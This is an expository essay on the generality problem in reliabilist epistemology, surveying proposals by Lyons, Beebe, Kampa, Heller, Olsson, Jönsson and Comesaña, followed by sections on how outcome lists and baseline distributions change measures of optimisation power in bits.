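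It also makes a large difference to the traveller among the barn façades. His truth-ratio in the county was 10%, because 100 of the 1,000 structures were real barns, but he recognises barns by the same process he uses for silos, sheds and tractors. Suppose he makes 19,000 other judgments in the county with that process, and 98% of them are true. His truth-ratio is then (100 + 18,620) ÷ 20,000, or 93.6%. Lyons regards this as an advantage, because it fits the usual judgment that the traveller is justified.

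The same averaging also gives a result that is harder to accept. A birdwatcher might use one algorithm for all birds and, without knowing it, identify some species much better than others. Suppose 90% of the birds she sees are robins and the rest are warblers. If she is right about 98% of the robins and 40% of the warblers, her truth-ratio is 92.2%. If no parameter separates the robin cases from the warbler cases, Lyons has to say that her beliefs about warblers are as well justified as her beliefs about robins. He reports that Michael Bishop and Klemens Kappel both told him this was wrong.

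He defends it by describing someone who "multiplies" by adding. This person always gets 2 × 2 right, but the belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is still unjustified, because adding is a bad way to multiply. The example shows that success with one input isn't enough, but something about the birdwatcher is still odd. If she moved to a wood where half the birds were warblers, her truth-ratio would fall to 69%, and her beliefs about robins might stop being justified even though she still recognised robins just as well. Lyons could reply that this depends on which situations we count, a question he has set aside. He adds that in real cases such differences usually have a psychological source. For example, she might check seven features before calling something a blue jay and only two before calling something a crow, and the number of features *is* a parameter.

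Lyons's rule also leads to other verdicts that he didn't set out to defend. Suppose people judge an argument valid whenever they fail to think of a counterexample within a few tenths of a second. They will sometimes accept an invalid argument, such as "if it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained". Because the process doesn't depend on logical form, under his rule this conclusion would be just as justified as one they reached in the same way from a valid argument. Lyons accepts this, arguing that a good process can have an unlucky result.

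Lyons at first found the consequences for hallucination "appalling" and considered giving up the project. If a neuroscientist stimulated someone's eyes exactly as a real dagger would, the resulting belief would be justified because it would come from the ordinary process of seeing. Macbeth's dagger comes from terror and guilt, probably by a very different and much less reliable algorithm, so his belief is unjustified, even if his experience is just like seeing a dagger. Lyons came to accept this by comparing Macbeth to a novice prospector whose desire for gold makes a yellow rock look like gold to him. Many philosophers think the prospector's belief is unjustified. Whether or not Lyons is right about these cases, they are evidence that he isn't choosing process types to fit his opinions.

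Lyons's account leaves two gaps. He admits that he can't say exactly which psychological laws there are, so he can't guarantee that his rule admits neither too many parameters nor too few. Some parameters may also vary continuously, so two process tokens might hardly ever share all their values. He answers, much as Alston would, that a type with only one instance need not be perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, just as a coin that someone flips once and then destroys need not have been biased. We could instead sort the values into ranges, but we would need a reason for choosing one width over another, because wider ranges would mix better conditions with worse ones and so change the truth-ratio. Lyons says only that such sorting methods could be worked out in general and in advance.

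### The broadest uniform class

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that statistics could be used to choose the type, where Lyons uses parameters. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) sets out the two parts of Beebe's proposal in order to test them.

Beebe began with Marr's view that we can explain any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. He required all tokens of a relevant type to solve the same problem by the same procedure. They must also share a cognitive architecture, meaning a set of basic mental capacities, but they need not be physically alike.

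This rules out types such as "sight", which covers many procedures, but it doesn't rule out irrelevant detail. If all the tokens of a type use the same procedure, so do all those that occur in middle-aged men on Wednesdays. Beebe therefore added a statistical test. A factor C is statistically relevant to a result B within a class A when

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A class is homogeneous if no way of dividing it changes the probability of B, the production of a true belief. From the types that pass the test based on Marr's levels, Beebe selected the broadest homogeneous one that contains the process token.

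Suppose Smith's procedure produces true beliefs 80% of the time overall, 90% of the time when the object is close, and 97% of the time when it is both close and in bright light. Distance and light both affect reliability, so we divide the type by both. If the figure is still 97% on Wednesdays, we don't divide by day, and if nothing else changes it either, we stop at "close and in bright light". The rule seems to avoid both of Feldman's problems, because we divide the type until it no longer mixes more reliable cases with less reliable ones, and then stop.

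Goldman wondered whether there would always be a class that met Beebe's conditions. Dutant and Olsson prove that it hardly matters, because the rule fails either way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the rule selects a type T for a process token that produced a true belief. T must then be homogeneous.
2. Consider the tokens of T that produced true beliefs, and call this subtype T+. Its truth-ratio is 100%. Since every token of T solves the same problem in the same way, so does every token of T+.
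3. If T had a truth-ratio of less than 100%, narrowing it to T+ would change the probability of a true belief, and T would not be homogeneous.
4. So T has a truth-ratio of 100%.
5. By the same reasoning, if the token produced a false belief, its relevant type has a truth-ratio of 0%.

So if Beebe's rule selects a type at all, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable type and every false belief from a perfectly unreliable one. A true belief that came from wishful thinking would therefore be justified. If the rule selects no type, reliabilism doesn't determine whether a belief is justified. In the Smith example, we were wrong to stop at 97%, because we could still have divided the type into the 97% of tokens that produced true beliefs and the 3% that didn't.

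Dutant and Olsson try two remedies that ignore small differences. The first counts a factor only if it moves the truth-ratio across the threshold for justification. Under this rule, a type that contains both true and false beliefs is still not homogeneous. If the threshold is 90%, narrowing a type at 80% to its true beliefs moves it above the threshold, and narrowing a type at 97% to its false beliefs moves it below. The second remedy counts a factor only if it changes the truth-ratio by some minimum amount, such as 30 percentage points. Narrowing a type at 80% to its true beliefs then makes too small a difference to count, but narrowing it to its false beliefs changes the ratio by 80 points. One of the two changes is always at least 50 points, so any minimum below that leads to the same result.

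The trouble comes from dividing the beliefs by whether they are true. Beebe adapted his test from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who devised it to solve the reference-class problem and ruled out such divisions. When we estimate the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn, we may consider every third draw or the left-handed draws, but not "the draws of a red ball", because we can't tell which draws those are without knowing the results. Beebe left this condition out. If we put it back, T+ is no longer an allowed subtype and the proof fails.

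Dutant and Olsson then offer a counterexample. Smith is bad at identifying trees and calls anything with biggish leaves a maple. Her belief that she is looking at a maple is unjustified, even if it happens to be true. But while 10% of the big-leaved trees she meets are maples, 95% of those in one grove are, so her procedure works well there. Being in that grove makes a large difference to her truth-ratio, and we can tell that she is there without checking whether her belief is true. Under Beebe's rule, we would therefore take the grove into account and count her belief as justified. We could exclude the grove by hand, but we would also have to exclude the presence of maple DNA, maples a few seconds earlier, and so on.

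The example shows a difference between reliabilism and the reference-class problem in medicine. When we estimate the chance that a woman of 70 will live to 80, we want to use every fact that affects it, and Salmon's method is designed to do that. Applied to Smith's belief, the same method gives the probability that the belief is true in her exact circumstances. This probability can be high because of where she is standing, no matter how badly she judges trees. Dutant and Olsson conclude that justification does not correspond to this probability. A reliabilist therefore has to leave out some facts that affect whether a belief is true, and statistics alone cannot show which ones.

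Restricting the subtypes to natural kinds might rule out "beliefs formed in a maple grove", which hardly sounds like a natural kind. But psychologists, neurologists and chemists sort the same events into different kinds. Dutant and Olsson see no guarantee that these kinds will coincide, or that combining a psychological kind with a neurological one will produce a kind in any science.

They also show that there can be more than one broadest homogeneous class. The table below adapts their example, with one belief in each cell.

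| | Close | Far away |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | True | True |
| Dim light | True | False |

The whole set has a truth-ratio of 75% and is not homogeneous. The classes "bright light" and "close" are each homogeneous, with a truth-ratio of 100%. A belief formed close up in bright light belongs to both classes, and neither class contains the other.

This objection is less damaging than the others. Dutant and Olsson note that a reliabilist could manage with several types if they all led to the same verdict, as they do here. A homogeneous class has the same truth-ratio as any of its subtypes, and "close and in bright light" is a subtype of both classes, so both must have its truth-ratio. Two homogeneous classes that contain the same belief could have different truth-ratios only if we banned some subtypes, for example by admitting only natural kinds.

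### Kampa's repair

In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts the proof against Beebe but thinks one more condition can save the approach. Under this condition, a subtype is admissible only if its tokens solve a narrower problem, use a narrower procedure or share a narrower architecture than the tokens of the containing type. "Narrower" is meant in the sense that "mauve" is narrower than "purple", since everything mauve is purple but some purple things are not mauve.

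Suppose a type has five tokens, of which three produce true beliefs and two produce false ones. All five solve the same problem in the same way and with the same architecture, so the three successful tokens do not form an admissible subtype. Kampa concludes that the relevant type for all five is the original one, with a truth-ratio of 60%. For the same reason, a difference in date or place does not create an admissible subtype.

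Kampa's condition, as worded, does not quite give this result. He requires the relevant type to be both admissible and homogeneous, but he keeps Beebe's definition of "homogeneous", on which a type is not homogeneous if any division of it changes the probability. The type with five tokens is therefore not homogeneous, because we can still divide it into true and false beliefs. The rule would then select no type, which is the other half of Dutant and Olsson's dilemma. To get the 60%, we have to count only divisions into admissible subtypes, which is probably what Kampa intends.

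Kampa considers the objection that someone might describe the problem, procedure and architecture so precisely that only one token fits. He replies that another person could always solve exactly the same problem in the same way. If nobody ever does, reliabilists can still ask how often such a process would produce true beliefs.

Kampa gives more attention to the objection that his condition leaves out the environment. Suppose Smith sees a duck on a sunny day and Jones sees one through fog. They seem to be solving the same problem by the same procedure, but Smith's belief is better justified. Kampa answers that the inputs partly define the problem. Sunshine and fog produce different visual inputs, so "perceiving in good conditions" is a narrower problem than "perceiving", and it is admissible after all.

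This answer undoes much of what the new condition had achieved. Suppose a procedure responds to 100 different visual inputs, all equally common. Eighty of them always lead to true beliefs, and the other 20 always lead to false ones. If a smaller set of inputs makes a narrower problem, the 80 good inputs define an admissible subtype with a truth-ratio of 100%, and the 20 bad ones define another with a truth-ratio of 0%. A belief then once again counts as reliably formed just when it is true, except when the same input sometimes leads to true beliefs and sometimes to false ones, as when a barn and a façade look exactly alike.

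Kampa suggests in a note that inputs need be no finer than the concepts a person applies to what she sees, so someone who can't tell mauve from purple gets the same input from both. This would reduce the number of inputs but wouldn't determine which sets of them make up a single problem. "Objects in good light" seems to be a reasonable set, while "the 80 inputs that Smith gets right" does not. To allow the first and exclude the second, Kampa would need a rule for how broadly to describe the problem a person is solving.

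## Choosing the type by context, ordinary naming or evidence

Mark Heller thought it unreasonable to ask reliabilists for a fixed rule about how broadly to describe a process. In *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality* (1995), he argued that the relevant type depends on the context of whoever is judging the belief. He pointed out that we apply the ordinary word "reliable" to single events that belong to many types, some much more reliable than others, and still understand one another.

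"Small" and "far" work similarly. A small elephant is small compared with other elephants, and a shop may be far for someone on foot but not for someone with a car. Conee and Feldman note that the reference class for a statement of probability also varies with context. An insurer who has asked only about a woman's age and a doctor who knows she smokes can give different chances of her reaching 80 without contradicting each other.

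Context might settle both how high a truth-ratio "reliable" requires and which type's truth-ratio counts. We expect a car to be more reliable when we have a plane to catch than when we are driving to the shops. Conee and Feldman accept that context can set the threshold in this way, but we can't apply a threshold until we know which type's truth-ratio to compare with it. Heller therefore also needs context to settle the type.

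Context sometimes makes clear which type a speaker means. In Conee and Feldman's example, Jones says that he has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill and putting it in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and says that the process he just used is reliable, we know which type he means because he has told us the options.

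Most conversations about belief aren't like this. Suppose Jones is in the room when Smith sees the maple, and he says she knows there is a maple nearby. He might be thinking of her as perceiving a familiar object at a reasonable distance or seeing a familiar tree in good light, or he might not be thinking about processes at all. Conee and Feldman conclude that the context doesn't single out a type, even though his remark is clearly true. They also see no reason to think its truth depends on which type he has in mind, if any.

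Their other objection is that the speaker may have the wrong process in mind. Jones sees Smith catch a brief glimpse of a bird in poor light and name its species. He says that her belief is unjustified because he assumes she relied on the glimpse. But Smith recognised the bird by its song, so her belief is justified and the reliability of glimpses in poor light is irrelevant.

Heller could reply that context may select only from types the process really belongs to. This would exclude Jones's mistaken description, but then nothing in Jones's context selects the right type. Ernest Sosa suggested asking instead which types the believer's community can usefully generalise about. Conee and Feldman observe that there may be several such types for the same belief.

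A reliabilist could also accept that nothing fixes the type once and for all. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, reports that Klemens Kappel takes this view and doesn't think it is fatal to reliabilism. The view is easiest to accept for borderline beliefs, about which people disagree anyway, and harder to accept for Smith's belief about the maple, which seems justified no matter who is discussing it or what they have in mind.

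### The names people choose

Everyday language has many names for what Smith did, and Conee and Feldman argue that looking for her "habit" of forming beliefs doesn't help much. She may have habits of concentrating when she looks carefully, recalling which trees grow in the area, and counting the points on leaves, and she may use all three at once. If she happens to notice a cardinal on a branch, she may use no habit at all, but she is still justified in believing that it is there.

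Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, argues that people nevertheless tend to settle on the same name. He relies on research from the 1970s by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who studied sets of categories such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They found that people strongly prefer the middle level, which psychologists call the basic level, so someone who sees a kitchen chair will usually call it a chair. People also recognise things faster at this level, and children use its names earlier. In one of Rosch's studies, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between 530 and 533 of 540 responses used the same basic-level word for an object.

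Rosch's explanation is that we want categories to be both economical and informative. Broad categories are economical because they let us treat many things alike, but they may tell us very little. People in her study listed no features common to all furniture. They listed features such as legs, a seat and a back for chairs, and added none for kitchen chairs. Rosch therefore identified the basic level as the broadest level at which people list a cluster of common features.

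Olsson applies the same rule to ways of forming beliefs. He supposes that people would list no features for "perceiving", but for "seeing" they would say that the person is close to the object, that nothing opaque is in the way, and that the process is reliable enough for everyday purposes. For "seeing clearly" they would add only that the process is reliable enough for science or the law. If so, "seeing" is the basic level, and most people will describe Smith as seeing a tree and count the process as reliable.

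He also mentions research on how people divide up events, which bears on Weatherson's question about where a process begins. People might describe the same event as crossing the street, walking to school or getting an education. They tend to find descriptions on a medium time scale, such as walking to school, the most natural.

Goldman objected in correspondence that reliability may go up and down as we add detail to the description of a process. Suppose John believes that the person he sees is Susan, but something partly blocks his view. Seeing is reliable, but it becomes unreliable when we add that the thing seen is partly hidden, and reliable again when we add that the obstacle hides Susan's body but not her face. A rule that always chose "seeing" as the type would give the wrong result when the obstacle hid her face.

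Under Olsson's amended rule, we first determine whether the narrowest category that people have in mind is reliable. We then select the broadest category with the same rating.

| What the obstacle hides | Categories, from broad to narrow | Selected category |
|---|---|---|
| Susan's body | Seeing (reliable); partly hidden (unreliable); face visible (reliable) | Seeing |
| Susan's face | Seeing (reliable); partly hidden (unreliable); face hidden (unreliable) | Seeing something partly hidden |

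The verdicts are right, but the narrowest category determines them, and the basic level supplies only a name. The verdict therefore depends on where people stop adding detail. If Mary mentions that Susan has an identical twin in the same room, we could add "seeing the face of someone whose twin is present", which is unreliable, and John's belief would no longer count as justified. Olsson expects that in practice people would soon stop adding categories, which is probably true, but they might stop at different points in different conversations, so we would again need the context to settle the type.

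### Jönsson's experiments

Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as predicting what people would say, and he proposed a test. Two separate groups would see about twenty everyday scenes in which someone forms a belief. One group would judge whether the person was justified, and the other whether the belief was formed reliably, so that answers to one question couldn't influence answers to the other. On his reading, Conee and Feldman expect members of the first group to agree among themselves in clear cases and members of the second to disagree, because nobody has told them how to describe the process. Olsson expected agreement within both groups, and he expected the two groups' answers to match.

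In *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013), Martin Jönsson, Olsson's colleague at Lund University, reports three experiments he ran along these lines. In the first two, participants supplied their own names for ways of forming beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they watched clips in which characters reached various conclusions, then said how each character had arrived at the belief. They tended to choose the same verbs, although Jönsson gave them no verbal cues. Olsson reports that agreement on some items reached 100%.

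The third experiment concerned the types that people had named in this way. Judgments of these types' reliability correlated very strongly with judgments of whether the resulting beliefs were justified and whether they were knowledge. Goldman had worried that such answers might depend on the order of the examples, as answers about some philosophical thought experiments do. Olsson reports that Jönsson designed the study to rule this out.

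Jönsson (2015), in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, finds that people converge on these verbs much as they do on basic-level words such as "chair". But the verbs don't fall into a neat hierarchy, and people don't associate them with large sets of features. Olsson explains the agreement by Rosch's rule, which depends on both because it selects a level in a hierarchy by the features people list there. So people may well agree on "she saw it" for some other reason, and Jönsson regards Olsson's proposal as only partly confirmed.

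Even so, the experiments count against the idea that people can agree on a description only if someone has suggested one. According to Olsson's annotated bibliography of reliabilism, Goldman adopted this kind of solution in 2014.

### What agreement about names can show

Getting from these findings to a theory of what makes beliefs justified is harder. Even if everyone agrees that Smith "saw" the maple and that someone else "saw" a shape at dusk, Feldman's no-distinction problem remains, because both beliefs get the same rating when the type is "seeing".

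If asked, people would presumably rate Smith's process as more reliable than the other one. But then they would be taking the light into account, which the verb "saw" leaves out. Their judgments of reliability could closely match their judgments of justification even though the type they named was too broad to explain either.

The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. People may think a belief is justified because they think the process that produced it was reliable, as a reliabilist would expect. Or they may judge both justification and reliability by how good the person's evidence is. Someone who watches Wilma look at a tree in broad daylight can see that she has excellent evidence, and might therefore call her belief justified and her process reliable. Evidentialists would therefore expect much the same correlation. Asking separate groups, as Olsson suggested, wouldn't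 distinguish these explanations, because each group could still be responding to the evidence.

To test whether judgments of justification follow reliability or evidence, we need cases in which the evidence looks good but the process is unreliable, or the reverse. The victims of the evil demon are one such case, and the common judgment that they are justified favours evidentialism unless we measure reliability over situations in our world. For an everyday case, we could describe to people a witness who makes a confident identification from a clear memory, then tell them that witnesses like this are often wrong. If they stopped judging the witness justified, that would be some evidence for reliabilism, although an evidentialist could say that they were responding to the new information.

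The reliability people attribute to a process can also differ from the reliability it has. Suppose everyone describes what the witness did as "recognising" the suspect and thinks that recognition is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. On a reliabilist theory with a threshold of 90%, the belief is unjustified no matter how many people think otherwise. We could at most learn from experiments on naming which type to investigate, and someone would then have to find out how often beliefs of that type are true.

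Researchers who study picture naming use "name agreement" for the share of participants who give the most common name. *The psychological reality of picture name agreement* points out that this measure describes a population, not each speaker. If half of all responses to a picture are "couch", each speaker might choose "couch" half the time, or half of them might always choose it and the rest never. If some people consistently say that Smith "saw" the maple and others that she "recognised" it, a reliabilist who uses ordinary naming to choose the type needs to decide whose description counts. Choosing the majority's would be simple, but Smith's belief could then become unjustified because enough people had changed their preferred verb, which would be strange.

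Olsson wouldn't be troubled by this, because he only wants to show that reliabilism fits our everyday concept of justification. He says his account describes how people classify processes, not how they ought to. In his earlier paper, he takes his standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a good definition of an existing concept should stay fairly close to ordinary use but also be exact, fruitful and simple. One of Carnap's examples was "fish", an everyday concept that zoologists replaced with a narrower one that excludes whales and seals, because they could state more general truths with it.

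The example suggests a limit to Olsson's appeal to naming. People who called whales fish might have agreed completely, but zoologists still had good reason to classify whales differently. Similarly, there may be good reasons to separate two processes that everyone calls "seeing", as Lyons does when he includes the contrast of the retinal image in the type.

Conee and Feldman could also question Olsson's reading of them. Their complaint about Heller was partly that the truth of "Smith knows that there is a maple nearby" doesn't depend on which process the speaker has in mind. That could be true even if all speakers had the same process in mind. Jönsson's findings weaken Conee and Feldman's claim that nothing makes one type stand out, but they don't show that the type that stands out determines justification.

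### Believing something on the basis of evidence

In *A Well-Founded Solution to the Generality Problem* (2006), Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant type has the form "believing p on the basis of evidence e". For Smith, p is that there is a maple nearby, and e is how the tree looks to her. We then ask how often people who believe p on the basis of e are right.

This handles Feldman's example of the distant animal well. Suppose that when people see a pale shape of a certain kind on a hillside, it is an animal in 98 cases out of 100 and a mountain goat in 70. Someone who sees such a shape has the same evidence for believing that it is an animal and for believing that it is a mountain goat, but the two beliefs belong to different types because their contents differ. The truth-ratios are 98% and 70%, so the belief that it is an animal counts as better justified. Smith's belief about the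 bird also gets the right type, because she based it on the song she heard and not on the glimpse that Jones had in mind.

The types in Comesaña's rule specify particular evidence but not whether that evidence is any good. Whether it justifies the belief still depends on the truth-ratio, so the rule is not the disguised evidentialism that Conee and Feldman warned against.

The rule uses the idea of basing a belief on evidence, which might seem borrowed from a rival theory, but Comesaña replies that everybody needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Arthur, who has justified beliefs from which a further claim follows but accepts that claim only because he hopes it is true. Arthur has good evidence, but his belief isn't justified because he didn't base it on that evidence. An evidentialist therefore has to distinguish having evidence from using it. Comesaña argues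 that any attempt to explain this difference runs into the generality problem or something very like it. If evidentialists can take basing for granted, so can reliabilists.

That seems fair as a reply to evidentialists, but it doesn't settle how finely to describe e. Smith responded to the exact outline of one leaf, to its pointed lobes, and to the sight of something leafy. If 95% of the trees with such lobes are maples but only 10% of all leafy trees are, the truth-ratio of her type could be 95% or 10%, depending on which description we use. We might require e to include everything in her experience that affected her belief, but the type would then be very narrow, and Conee and Feldman's objections to Alston's maximally specific types would apply.

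The most serious of these objections concerns necessary truths, such as the one Goldman's Nelson believed. Because Comesaña's types specify p, they too are perfectly reliable whenever p is necessary. Suppose someone believes that 23 × 14 = 322 because the last phone number he saw ended in 322. The type is "believing that 23 × 14 = 322 on the basis of a phone number that ends in 322", and its truth-ratio is 100%. On Comesaña's view, his belief is therefore justified, but it plainly isn't.

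We could try a broader type, such as "believing that a product equals the last three digits of a phone number". If the products all have three digits and the phone numbers end at random, the truth-ratio falls to about one in 1,000, which seems much fairer. But this type groups his belief with others that have different contents and evidence. To do this in general, we need a rule for which beliefs and evidence are similar enough to group together, and this is the generality problem again.

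Conee and Feldman's whale example causes similar trouble with "that is a whale" and "that is a mammal", two claims about a particular animal that could each have been false, so we can't handle necessary truths as an isolated exception. Suppose that things with a certain look are whales 95% of the time. Since all whales are mammals, people who judge from that look that they are seeing a mammal must be right at least 95% of the time. On Comesaña's rule, the belief that the animal is a mammal must therefore be at least as well justified as the belief that it is a whale, if both rest on the same evidence. But someone who recognises whales easily and only guesses that they are mammals does seem less justified in the second belief.

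One could add background beliefs to the evidence, so that an expert who knows that whales are mammals has different evidence from someone who is guessing. This gives the two people different types, but it doesn't lower the truth-ratio of the guesser's type, because the guess is still right whenever the animal is a whale. In both examples, the believer doesn't grasp the connection between the evidence and the claim, but the connection still makes the belief true. The truth-ratio for a single belief on a single body of evidence is therefore the same whether the believer understands that connection or is just lucky.

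### Whether every theory needs a solution

Comesaña's reply about basing is one of several attempts to show that the generality problem isn't unique to reliabilism. Jonathan Adler and Michael Levin argued in 2002 that it would also affect the processes scientists mention in explanations, and took this as a sign that the problem was an illusion. Olsson points out that critics use the problem as a reason to prefer other theories, so it matters whether those theories share it.

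Critics object that without a rule for choosing the type, even someone who knew every relevant fact couldn't use reliabilism to determine who is justified. Lacking a practical way to tell who is justified isn't enough to make the missing rule a problem. Olsson notes that other theories of justification usually don't provide one either, and Feldman had said in 1985 that a solution needn't.

Bishop argues that any plausible theory faces this complaint in at least some cases. He starts from what he calls reflective justification, in which a person is justified in a belief because she knows that she reached it by a highly reliable way of reasoning. One of his examples is Sandra, who relies on a model for predicting heart attacks. The argument runs as follows:

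1. Any plausible theory must allow that Sandra can be justified because she knows that her way of reasoning is highly, though not perfectly, reliable.
2. Her reasoning on this occasion also belongs to countless other types, with different truth-ratios.
3. The theory must therefore explain why the reliability of the type she has in mind is the one that matters.
4. So any plausible theory needs a solution to the generality problem, at least for cases like hers.

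Sandra's trust in the experts who told her about the model doesn't solve the problem. If that trust is justified because she knows that they are usually right, the same question arises about their testimony. Bishop doesn't mind if someone reserves the name "generality problem" for reliabilism, since the wider problem would be just as hard under another name.

In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) replies that an evidentialist can explain, without facing any similar problem, why people in Bishop's examples are justified. He thinks some other theories of justification can do this too.

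To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Sandra knows only that the model is right about 90% of patients. It is right about only 60% of patients with diabetes, and her patient has diabetes, but she has no way of knowing either fact. An evidentialist can say that the 90% matters because it is part of her evidence and the 60% is not. The evidentialist then needs no further rule for choosing between the types. A reliabilist can't give this answer so easily, because under reliabilism truth-ratios can affect justification whether or not anybody knows them.

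Bishop's argument is more convincing when Sandra knows more than one accuracy figure for the model. Suppose she learns that it is right for 60% of patients with diabetes and 95% of patients under 50. Her patient is a 45-year-old with diabetes, and she has no figure for patients under 50 who have diabetes. An evidentialist has to say how far these facts support the model's prediction for this patient. Telling Sandra to go by her evidence doesn't settle that, because weighing the two figures raises the reference-class problem again.

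So Bishop seems right that evidentialists can't avoid choosing among classes. Their account of what a person's evidence supports has to cover evidence that consists of conflicting frequencies. But an evidentialist can say that Sandra's evidence is inconclusive and that she should suspend judgment until she has figures for younger patients with diabetes. That is a definite verdict, and it doesn't affect Smith's belief about the maple, because Smith's evidence contains no such conflict. By contrast, a reliabilist who suspended judgment whenever a process belonged to types with conflicting truth-ratios would have to do so for Smith too, and for almost everyone else.

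## How the choice of outcomes changes the number of bits

A taxi driver knows eight routes to the station and takes the second fastest. If each route is one possible outcome, she scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least as good as hers and log₂(8/2) = 2. But the score depends on what we count as one route. The slowest route crosses a car park with nine rows, and if we count each row as a separate route, there are 16 outcomes and she scores 3 bits. The fastest crosses a bridge with three lanes, and if we instead count each lane separately, there are 10 outcomes, four of them at least as good as hers, and she scores about 1.3 bits. The four fastest all go through the town centre, and if we instead count those four as one route, there are five outcomes and she scores about 2.3 bits.

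| How we list the outcomes | Share at least as good as hers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight routes | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| The slowest route split into nine | 2/16 | 3 bits |
| The fastest route split into three | 4/10 | 1.32 bits |
| The four fastest routes merged into one | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |

She makes the same journey in every row, but the score changes because counting treats all the items on a list as equally likely. When we split the slowest route into nine, the probability that a driver choosing at random takes that route rises from 1/8 to 9/16.

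The last row shows this most clearly. "Through the centre" stands for four of the eight original routes, which were equally likely, so we could also give it a probability of 4/8, and she would score only 1 bit instead of 2.32. To choose between these scores, we need to know the baseline distribution, which here means how often someone who wasn't trying to save time would go through the centre. When we counted outcomes, we assumed without noticing that they were all equally likely.

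*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore recommends using a default probability distribution even when there are few enough outcomes to count. If each of the eight routes has a probability of 1/8, and each lane of the bridge has a third of that, the fastest two routes have a combined probability of 1/4, so the driver gets 2 bits whether or not we distinguish the lanes. Dividing up the car park doesn't change the number of bits either.

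Merging the four fastest routes still lowers her score, because it groups her route with two slower ones. Once we have fixed the probabilities, merging outcomes lowers the score only if it groups the achieved outcome with a worse one. Drawing finer distinctions can raise the score. If her route takes either 12 or 14 minutes, with equal probability under the baseline, and she does it in 12, the share at least as good falls to 1/8 + 1/16, and her score rises to 2.42 bits.

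Without a baseline, we could also inflate a score by listing absurd outcomes. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagines adding "a zillion ways to break the laws of physics" to the list. If we add 8,184 impossible journeys to the eight routes and rank them all last, even a driver who takes the slowest real route is in the top 8 of 8,192 and scores 10 bits. If the baseline gives the impossible journeys a probability of zero, she scores 0 bits.

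Tim Tyler, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, complained that the score seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem space. This is a fair criticism of counting outcomes. With a baseline, extra outcomes matter only to the extent that they might really have happened. Even then, a larger space doesn't necessarily make the task harder. As Shane Legg noted in the comments on *Optimization*, a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if everything slopes towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be nearly impossible to find if the space has little structure.

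### Equally likely outcomes

People often explain a score of about 20 bits by saying that it would take a million random tries to do as well. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what a random try is. One answer is to count outcomes, but there isn't always one correct list of equally likely outcomes to count.

The traditional way to find such a list is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. It says that we should give alternatives the same probability if we have no reason to expect one rather than another. Keynes warned that this could lead to contradictions. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells one of his examples, in which we haven't seen the cover of a book. We have no reason to expect red rather than not-red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, so the three probabilities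 add up to 3/2.

Always using the most detailed list of outcomes does not guarantee the right number of bits. Suppose we want as many heads as possible from two coins. If the possible outcomes are no heads, one head and two heads, then getting two heads gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If we list "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" separately, there are four outcomes, and two heads gives 2 bits. The second answer is correct for fair, independent tosses, but Norton points out that this is because of how people toss coins, not because the list is longer. Coins in a collector's display probably show one head and one tail, so that visitors can see both sides.

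In physics, the longer list can even be the wrong one. Photons follow Bose–Einstein statistics, so if two photons can each be in either of two states, "both in the first state", "one in each" and "both in the second state" are equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that different statistics apply to electrons, and that nobody could have worked out in advance which particles follow which rule, so physicists had to find out by experiment.

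When outcomes vary continuously, there is no most detailed list of them, because we can always divide an interval again. The encyclopedia gives the example, adapted from Bas van Fraassen, of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we know only the range of sizes, we could treat every side length as equally likely, or every face area, or every volume, but these assumptions contradict one another.

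Suppose a machine is trying to make the cubes large and produces one with a side of 0.5 feet. The table also gives its score if it is trying to make them small.

| What we treat as uniform | Probability of a side of at least 0.5 | Score if larger is better | Score if smaller is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Area of face | 3/4 | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| Volume | 7/8 | 0.19 bits | 3 bits |

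A cube with a side of 0.5 has a volume of 0.125. If volume is uniformly distributed, seven cubes in eight are at least that large, so the machine has done almost nothing if it was aiming for a large cube. If it was aiming for a small one, the result is quite impressive, because only one cube in eight is that small.

How much the length and volume scores differ depends on the target. If the target is large cubes and the machine gets very close to the maximum, the scores never differ by more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which hardly matters if they are around 50 bits. But if the target is small cubes and the machine makes one with a side of 1/1,024, it scores 10 bits by length and 30 bits by volume. With this target, the volume score is always three times the length score, however small the cube.

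The cubes are a simple version of a paradox that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord "at random". What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? We could choose the chord in at least three ways:

- Fix one end at a corner of the triangle and choose the angle at random. The probability is 1/3.
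- Choose a random distance from the centre, along a radius, and draw the chord at right angles to it. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The midpoint has to fall within a circle of half the radius, so the probability is 1/4.

A system that prefers long chords and draws one exactly as long as a side of the triangle would therefore score 1.58 bits, 1 bit or 2 bits. Bertrand concluded that none of the three probabilities is right or wrong, and that the question is "badly posed".

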